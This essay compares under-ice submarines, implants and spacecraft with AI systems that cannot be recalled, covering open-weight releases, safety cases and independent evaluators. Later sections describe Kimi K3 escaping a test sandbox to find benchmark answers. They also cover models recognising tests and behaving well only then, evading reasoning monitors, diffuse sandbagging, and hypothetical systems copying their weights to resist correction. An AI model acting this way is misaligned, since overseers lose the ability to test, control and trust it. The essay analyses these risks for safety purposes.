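Little testing of learned navigation under ice has been published, and the clearest example predates the loss of Ran. DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, used machine learning to train its submarine DeepLeng to find its way back and dock. *Under-Ice Field tests with an AUV in Abisko/Torneträsk* (Hildebrandt, Creutz and colleagues, 2022) reports trials in a frozen Swedish lake in March 2022. A lake is a sensible place to start because a team is much more likely to retrieve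 a vehicle there than from under an ice shelf.

Submarines usually measure their speed by bouncing sound off the seabed, which fails when the seabed is out of range, as it can be in the deep sea. In *Learning-Based System Identification for DVL-Constrained AUV Localization*, Zhou, Gezer and colleagues (2026) trained three small networks to estimate speed from motion sensors, depth, motor commands and power use. On three new missions, this gave a lower average position error than the usual sonar method.

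The size of the improvement depended on ocean currents, which the networks could not measure directly. A current can carry a vehicle sideways while barely changing the readings from its motors and motion sensors, so currents under an ice shelf could cause a distribution shift that the networks cannot detect. Field tests in open water would not establish how well the method works under the ice.

Other recent work relies on conventional methods. *Stochastic Guidance of Buoyancy Controlled Vehicles under Ice Shelves using Ocean Currents* (2024) describes a way to steer drifting vehicles using a model of the currents and the model's uncertainty. In simulation, the best policy brought 88.8 percent of the vehicles to the target zone. TU Braunschweig's *Space research beneath the ice* (2026) describes lake tests of a small submarine with software that detects faulty navigation sensors and keeps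 enough information available for the submarine to return. The team planned a larger test in Antarctica for the end of 2026.

*Enabling Under Ice Glider Operations* (Wang, Allsup and colleagues, 2026) describes using written rules to adapt an underwater glider for short trips under sea ice. Gliders move by changing their buoyancy. A standard glider aborts its mission and surfaces when it detects a leak. Under ice, the new software blocks that abort, moves the glider to shallower water to reduce the pressure, and steers it towards the exit.

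When the battery runs low on the way in, the glider turns back and recalculates when to surface. If it was due to turn around after 10 hours and surface after 20, but turns back after 6, it should surface after 12. This assumes that it travels at the same speed in both directions, but a current could make the speeds differ.

Before surfacing, the glider checks the water temperature, the thickness of the ice above it, its position relative to the expected ice edge, and whether it can receive GPS. Any of these checks can be wrong, so the software requires fewer of them as the need to surface becomes more urgent. This is a sensible compromise because a glider that required perfect evidence of open water might never surface.

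### What doctors can change in an implant

An implanted defibrillator detects dangerous heart rhythms through wires called leads and can stop them with an electric shock. A brain stimulator sends pulses through electrodes in the brain, and some models adjust the pulses to the brain signals they record. Both devices can store records of what they sensed and did. Many defibrillators also send these records to a clinic through a bedside unit or phone, so doctors can detect faults remotely, which operators could not do with a submarine under ice.

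Doctors can change many of an implant's settings by radio, including the heart rate at which a defibrillator acts and the strength of a stimulator's pulses. Some devices also accept new *firmware*, the basic software that runs them. In August 2017 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) announced a firmware update that fixed a security flaw in about 465,000 pacemakers in the United States. The update took about three minutes and required a clinic visit, because the pacemaker ran in a basic backup mode during the process.

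Experience with earlier updates suggested that 0.003 percent of the pacemakers would stop working completely, which would have meant about 14 failures if every patient had received the update. Another 0.161 percent were likely to return to the old firmware after an incomplete update.

A worn-out battery, a broken lead or failed electronics in an implanted device usually requires surgery. In 2007 Medtronic stopped selling a type of defibrillator lead that was prone to fracture, after surgeons had implanted about 268,000 of them. A fractured lead could cause needless shocks or prevent a necessary one. But removing a lead can tear a vein or the heart, so doctors left many working leads in place and monitored them.

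These devices rely less on learned models than their behaviour might suggest. A typical defibrillator uses written rules about how fast and regular the heartbeat is to determine whether to shock, and often also compares the heartbeat with a stored example of the patient's normal beat. Medtronic's adaptive brain stimulator, which the FDA approved for Parkinson's disease in February 2025, changes its output when the strength of a chosen brain signal crosses limits a clinician has set.

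Learned models are more common outside the body. Medtronic's AccuRhythm AI, for example, runs on servers and filters out false alarms from an implanted heart monitor. The company can improve the model without changing the implant. If the model wrongly filters out an alarm, it can hide a real problem from the doctor, but it cannot directly cause a shock because the monitor only records the heartbeat and delivers no treatment.

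### Approving updates in advance

A manufacturer normally needs a new FDA review before it makes a significant change to a medical device. That is slow for a model that could improve with each new batch of data. In 2022 Congress gave the FDA explicit authority to approve *predetermined change control plans*, which let a manufacturer make specified changes later without a new application for each one. The FDA's guidance of December 2024 on such plans for AI asks for three parts:

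- A description of modifications lists the planned changes and says whether they will apply to every device or vary between places or patients.
- A modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update, and which results the new version must achieve.
- An impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes, both separately and together, and explains how the tests will control the risks.

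A plan for a model that checks heart recordings might allow retraining on recordings from more hospitals. The new version might have to find at least 98 percent of the dangerous rhythms in a fixed set of recordings from other patients, and at least 95 percent in every age group. If it found 99 percent overall but only 90 percent in patients over 80, the manufacturer could not release it under the plan. Using the model to trigger shocks would be a new use, which would need a new application.

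Caption Guidance, which the FDA authorised in February 2020, was one of the earliest products whose authorisation included a plan for later changes. The software shows the person holding an ultrasound probe how to move it to get a good picture of the heart. A clinician still sees the pictures, so a bad update would be easier to notice than in an implant that acts alone. The example shows that a regulator can approve updates in advance, but it is weak support for doing so with a model that decides when to shock a heart.

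### Comparison with spacecraft

| | Submarine under an ice shelf | Implant | Spacecraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observe | Little or no contact until it returns | Stored records, radio reports and the patient's symptoms | Telemetry, sometimes hours late |
| Diagnose | From its logs and hardware, if it returns | From its records and medical tests | From telemetry and tests on a copy |
| Change | Between missions | Settings by radio, and sometimes firmware | By uplink, while the radio and computer work |
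| Retrieve | After every successful mission | By surgery, which can harm the patient | Rarely |
| Who bears the loss | The owner, the insurer and the scientists | Mainly the patient | The owner, its funders and any crew |

Setting an acceptable probability of loss suits a submarine because the owner who sets the limit also bears much of the loss. The same is true of most uncrewed spacecraft. For an implant, the manufacturer and the regulator decide what risk is acceptable, but the patient lives with the result. Patients therefore need to know the risk and be free to refuse it, and a limit agreed between the manufacturer and the regulator does not ensure either.

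A spacecraft team could set such a limit for a single learned function. Suppose a space agency accepts a 2 percent chance of losing a lander and allows the vision model a quarter of that, or 0.5 percent. The team would need about 600 independent, realistic simulated landings without a failure. The agency should choose this limit before it sees the test results, as with the limits in a safety case.

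The rest of the Autosub3 method is harder to apply to a learned model. Experts can predict what a flooded actuator would do under ice, but if a network misjudged one shadow, they would struggle to predict where else it will go wrong. A survival curve by distance also assumes that risk depends mainly on how far the vehicle has travelled, while a model's risk may depend much more on what the vehicle encounters.

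Running progressively harder trial missions also works well for rovers and satellites, and Curiosity's team introduced AEGIS in a similar way. But a trial tests a machine only in the conditions it encounters. Autosub3's first three missions turned back after 30 kilometres, so they could not show how it would handle the ice 55 kilometres in. A lander cannot try an easier version of its final descent first, so its team has to use simulations, aircraft or drop tests instead.

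Spacecraft teams could also adopt change plans without waiting for a regulator to require them. SpIRIT's team trained its update on clear pictures only. A change plan could have required training on both clear and cloudy scenes, and required the new version to pass a test with at least 60 clear pictures before it could discard anything. The actual test included only three, so the new version would not have been approved under that rule.

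## What does this suggest for AI systems that cannot be recalled?

Operators cannot retrieve a distant spacecraft, but they can often send it new software. Whether developers of other AI systems can update them depends mainly on who controls the computers that hold the weights.

### Released weights, hosted models and systems that resist correction

Some companies publish their models' weights, so anyone with enough computing power can run the models. Nobody can recall these open-weight models once people have downloaded them, as Constantin (2026) notes in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The developer can publish a better version but cannot make anyone install it. In this respect, released weights are harder to correct than Voyager 1, which still responds to commands, although they take about a day to arrive.

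A hosted model stays on its developer's servers, and people use it over the internet. The developer keeps logs and can change or withdraw the model within hours. The developer can stop a research model even faster. The safeguards in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) include a central system that can halt a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order.

The hardest case, still hypothetical, is a system that can resist correction, for example by copying its weights to computers its developer does not control, or by hiding a fault until nobody can stop the system.

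| | Released weights | Hosted model | System able to resist correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observe | Only through what others report | Logs of its use | Unreliably, if it hides its behaviour |
| Diagnose | On the developer's own copy | On the same model, with the logs | Poorly, for the same reason |
| Change | New version, which users can ignore | Within hours | Perhaps not at all |
| Withdraw | No | Within hours | Perhaps not at all |

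### What Moonshot removed before its release

The Chinese company Moonshot announced the open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 4 November. Much like a spacecraft team before launch, Moonshot had to put any safeguard it wanted in the weights there before it published them.

*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot noticed its model getting better at exploiting software flaws as training went on, although nobody had trained it to hack on purpose. Moonshot traced the skill to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in the reinforcement learning. It removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

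Moonshot then measured the effect. In each test task, the model received the source code and compiled version of a program such as the Linux kernel, along with a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code of an attacker's choosing. A version trained without the removal solved 90.5 percent of the tasks, and the released version solved 81 percent. The earlier Kimi K3 had solved 33.3 percent.

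The new training had therefore added about 57 percentage points, and the removal undid 9.5 of them, or a sixth. The removal was a weak safeguard, but it was a useful experiment because few developers publish a comparison of the same model with and without a precaution. The result suggests that hacking skill comes largely from general coding ability, which Moonshot wanted to keep.

Removing a skill is still a better idea for released weights than training the model to refuse, since users can train the refusals away. The Decoder reports that British and American government institutes found Kimi K3 helped with offensive hacking without objection, even without such training. Users could also restore the skills missing from K3.1 Pro by training it on security material. The model has about 2.8 trillion weights, which take up some 1.4 terabytes even at four bits each, so this would require a lot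 of hardware, but a government or a well-funded criminal group could probably do it.

Moonshot mainly defends the release by arguing that it did not give attackers new abilities. The company ranks K3.1 Pro below closed models that had been public for at least three months, and says such abilities should spread gradually so that defenders can use them too. Constantin adds that DeepSeek's rival open model scored 85.7 percent on the same test. If these claims are right, the release probably gave attackers little new.

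This defence is flawed because it works for every release. If each developer publishes a model slightly behind the best one available, open models keep getting more dangerous, and no single release is to blame. The director who approved Autosub3's missions under the ice first set an acceptable risk of loss, then asked whether the plan met it. Moonshot's limit, by contrast, rises whenever its competitors release a stronger model.

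### The argument that AI resembles a space probe

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute make the strongest case for comparing advanced AI to a spacecraft. They are writing about superintelligence, AI that is better than people at nearly every mental task.

They distinguish the time before an AI could overpower humanity from the time after. Until that point, people can switch off a bad system and try again, but afterwards a system with the wrong aims would not let them. A space probe reaches a similar point at launch. Its engineers can test parts on the ground for years, but the first complete test in real conditions comes when nobody can reach the probe to repair it by hand.

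This does not require a sudden leap in ability. Even if AI improves smoothly, some system will be the first that could win a conflict with humanity, and nobody will have tested a system in that position. A system with bad aims would also have good reason to behave well until then. Its record might look the same as that of a safe system, and a good record would then be poor evidence:

$$\frac{P(\text{safe} \mid \text{good record})}{P(\text{unsafe} \mid \text{good record})} = \frac{P(\text{safe})}{P(\text{unsafe})} \times \frac{P(\text{good record} \mid \text{safe})}{P(\text{good record} \mid \text{unsafe})}$$

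Suppose someone starts with odds of 9 to 1 that a system is safe, and that a safe system would certainly pass its tests. If an unsafe system would pass the same tests only 5 percent of the time, a pass raises the odds to 180 to 1. If an unsafe system would pass 95 percent of the time, a pass raises the odds only to about 9.5 to 1.

Yudkowsky and Soares think AI is a harder problem than a space probe. Engineers design a probe part by part and understand the physics, yet they still lose some. Developers of large models do not design the weights, and they cannot tell from the weights what a model will do in a new situation. Yudkowsky and Soares also think humanity would not get another attempt after a failure, as a space agency can when it loses a probe.

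The evidence from space supports part of Yudkowsky and Soares's argument. Ingenuity's 71 successful flights did not prepare it for smooth, sloping sand, and ispace's simulations left out the crater rim that led to its lander's error. But neither case involved a change as large as the one they have in mind, and both teams could have rehearsed the missing condition if they had thought of it. The argument is weaker if AI developers can also rehearse the dangerous step.

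### The case for gradual deployment

In *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025), OpenAI argued for releasing AI systems in order to learn from them. The company wrote that it had once pictured human-level AI arriving in a single moment, leaving little to do beforehand but practise. It now expected a series of increasingly capable systems, and thought the best way to make the next one safe was to learn from the current one. It argued that small failures would reveal faults while they were still easy to fix, and that society would have time to adapt.

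The researcher Paul Christiano (2022) answered an earlier version of Yudkowsky's argument in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. Christiano agrees that people must get it right on the first critical try, but he thinks they can learn useful things from earlier experiments and failures. Similarly, some of the methods that go into a new spacecraft have been used before its first flight.

Some small failures have already happened, and companies have responded. Constantin reports that Kimi K3 escaped a test sandbox, a closed computing environment, to look up a benchmark's answers online. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, from August 2026, gives two reasons for stronger safeguards: an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, and early evidence that a coming model might reach OpenAI's "critical" level of hacking ability. Cotra (2026) writes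 in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that OpenAI and Anthropic slowed some of their training after a wave of such incidents.

Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that all these lessons come from systems that could not have overpowered the people running them. A fix may remove the visible behaviour and leave its cause in place. Cotra has a similar worry, that it is hard to tell whether training makes a model behave better or only score better on benchmarks for good behaviour.

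Supporters of the gradual approach can answer that developers need not wait for accidents. They can deliberately train a model badly and see whether their tests detect it, much as a spacecraft team injects faults into a simulator. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which covers its models in summer 2026, uses experience with adversarially designed training in this way to assess misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. From this evidence alone, Anthropic concludes only that severe, pervasive misalignment of an unknown kind is "somewhat unlikely".

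The two sides mostly disagree about how closely such a rehearsal can resemble the real thing, and nobody has a good way to measure that. They also disagree about whether companies will stop when small failures give them reason to. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in 2026, but it also argues that a company that holds back alone can fall behind its competitors, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).

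The case for gradual deployment is much stronger for hosted models than for released weights. A developer that finds a fault in a hosted model can withdraw the model and apply what it learned. If the weights have been released, the faulty model stays in circulation and the developer can apply the lesson only to the next one.

### When a model can tell that it is being tested

Trials without failures are evidence about a mission only if they resemble it. A vision network may do worse on real craters than on simulated ones, but it doesn't behave well in the simulator in order to be approved for flight. A large language model might, because it can sometimes recognise a test. Test tasks often contain telltale signs, such as made-up company names or an implausibly easy chance to misbehave.

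Anthropic's *Risk Report* lists as a limitation that such awareness may be more common than the company believes. A model might also learn to evade monitors that read its reasoning.

The effect on the $3/n$ bound for a run without failures is easy to work out in a bad but simple case. Suppose that a model always behaves well when it recognises a test, and that it fails to recognise a fraction $q$ of the tests. Only those tests count, so the bound becomes

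$$p \approx \frac{3}{nq}$$

After 3,000 clean tests, a team would normally conclude that the failure rate is below one in 1,000. If the model recognised 90 percent of the tests as tests, the team could conclude only that the rate is below one in 100. If it recognised all but one in 1,000, only three tests would count, which is almost no evidence.

The team cannot simply correct for this, because it does not know $q$. It can ask the model whether a task looks like a test, or check its written reasoning for signs that it thinks so, but a model that hides its awareness would make $q$ seem larger than it is. The unrecognised tests may also be the simplest ones, where the model had little to get wrong.

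Developers can reduce the problem by building tests from real work and by checking how a model behaves in use. Both are much easier while the model is hosted, so a company has good reason to host a model for some months before releasing the weights. Moonshot first offered K3.1 Pro through its own services, but planned to publish the weights within two weeks.

### Limits that simple software can check

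Safety cages can also be applied to AI systems wherever simple software can check the limit. A company can keep an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks on a computer) off the internet, cap what it spends, or require a person's approval before it deletes files. None of this requires understanding the model's weights. OpenAI now uses a cage of this kind by running its frontier training without live internet access.

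But InnoCube's cage only had to contain a network with 39 inputs and three outputs, which had no means of attacking the cage. An AI agent that writes software can look for flaws in the software that confines it. Kimi K3's escape is a small example, and models are getting better at finding such flaws. Engineers who build a cage for an AI agent therefore have to treat the agent as a possible attacker, which no satellite team has had to do with its own controller.

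Many of the harms that matter in open-ended work cannot be prevented by a checkable limit, such as a maximum turning speed of 20 degrees per second for a satellite. No rule can decide whether a research summary is honest or whether a long program contains a deliberate weakness. Anthropic's *Risk Report* has a separate claim about "diffuse sandbagging", in which a model would do slightly worse work than it could across many tasks, though each piece of work might pass any simple check.

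Companies partly fill this gap with other learned models that monitor an agent's actions or reasoning and flag problems. ECSS advises spacecraft teams against relying on one learned model to monitor another, but AI companies can hardly follow that advice because people cannot read all of a million conversations. The companies can at least test whether the monitor misses the same cases that the monitored model gets wrong.

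A lander's team can check its simulator against known equations of motion, but no equations describe what people will ask a chatbot. Most spacecraft also have a safe mode. The developer of a hosted model has a better option, since it can switch the model off without losing it. This is harder once hospitals or power companies depend on the model, and if the weights have been released, the developer cannot switch off the copies other people hold.

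### Evaluators inside the companies

In October 2026 Anthropic began giving outsiders a view of its work similar to the one NASA's independent reviewers get. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announces employee-like access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can require some redactions but cannot veto what the evaluators publish.

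OpenAI followed in November with four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within a scope agreed with the company and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

**Technical independence** is the strongest of NASA's three kinds of independence here, because the evaluators did not build the models, but it is incomplete. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would disqualify many of METR's evaluators.

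**Managerial independence** is weaker. The evaluators' right to publish without a veto is valuable, but the companies let them in voluntarily and can end the arrangement. A NASA project cannot dismiss its independent reviewers this way, since only the agency's safety chief can approve an exception. However, NASA's reviewers cannot stop a launch either.

Anthropic accepts the principle of financial independence, under which evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Evaluators who work on the company's equipment already depend on it somewhat.

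The first results appeared on 5 November. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the evaluators could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other AI developers move faster. This is a real concern, but the redactions leave readers with a judgement they cannot check. Cotra argues that the field can't develop safety standards from opaque judgements, and that auditing is premature while there are no settled methods for measuring the risk.

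The access was still worth having, because without it nobody outside Anthropic would have known that the company's public report was more confident than the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Publicly, Anthropic put the effect below a factor of 2. In the private version, which METR read, it gave a central estimate just under 2 and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

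### What the safety arguments support so far

A spacecraft team can usually treat everything before launch as safe, but an AI model in training or testing may already be able to act on other computers. METR (2026) therefore finds it more promising to assess a whole company periodically than to check each model once at its public release.

OpenAI has drawn a similar conclusion about safety cases. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, says developers should have structured safety documents before they continue any large reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can soon be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new abilities emerge as models grow. By November OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and again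 before release. Requiring a review is progress, but its value depends on what would make a model fail. OpenAI's later proposal for rules shared between companies leaves open the exact threshold and how to pass.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* is the more detailed example, and its section on misalignment makes eight main claims. One is that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely". Four narrower claims support it, none stated more strongly than "unlikely". Several moderate pieces of evidence can together support a strong conclusion, but only if they do not share a weakness. Two of the four claims rest on experience with earlier models and on tests of the current ones. If the models could recognise tests, both claims would be less reliable for the same reason, which would be a common-cause failure in the argument.

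METR reviewed this section in October. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) draws only on Anthropic's internal version and was written under older terms that let the company veto the review. Anthropic made no redactions. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

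They agreed with the conclusion mainly because the models could not yet do enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because of the safeguards or the training. That reason disappears as the models improve. It is a bit like calling a lander safe because it is still on the ground, which may be true but doesn't show that it will land safely.

Even judging how capable a model is has become difficult. METR found that Anthropic's February report on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, most of the tests had become too easy by then, so the judgement rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible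 that those models had already crossed the threshold meant to give early warning.
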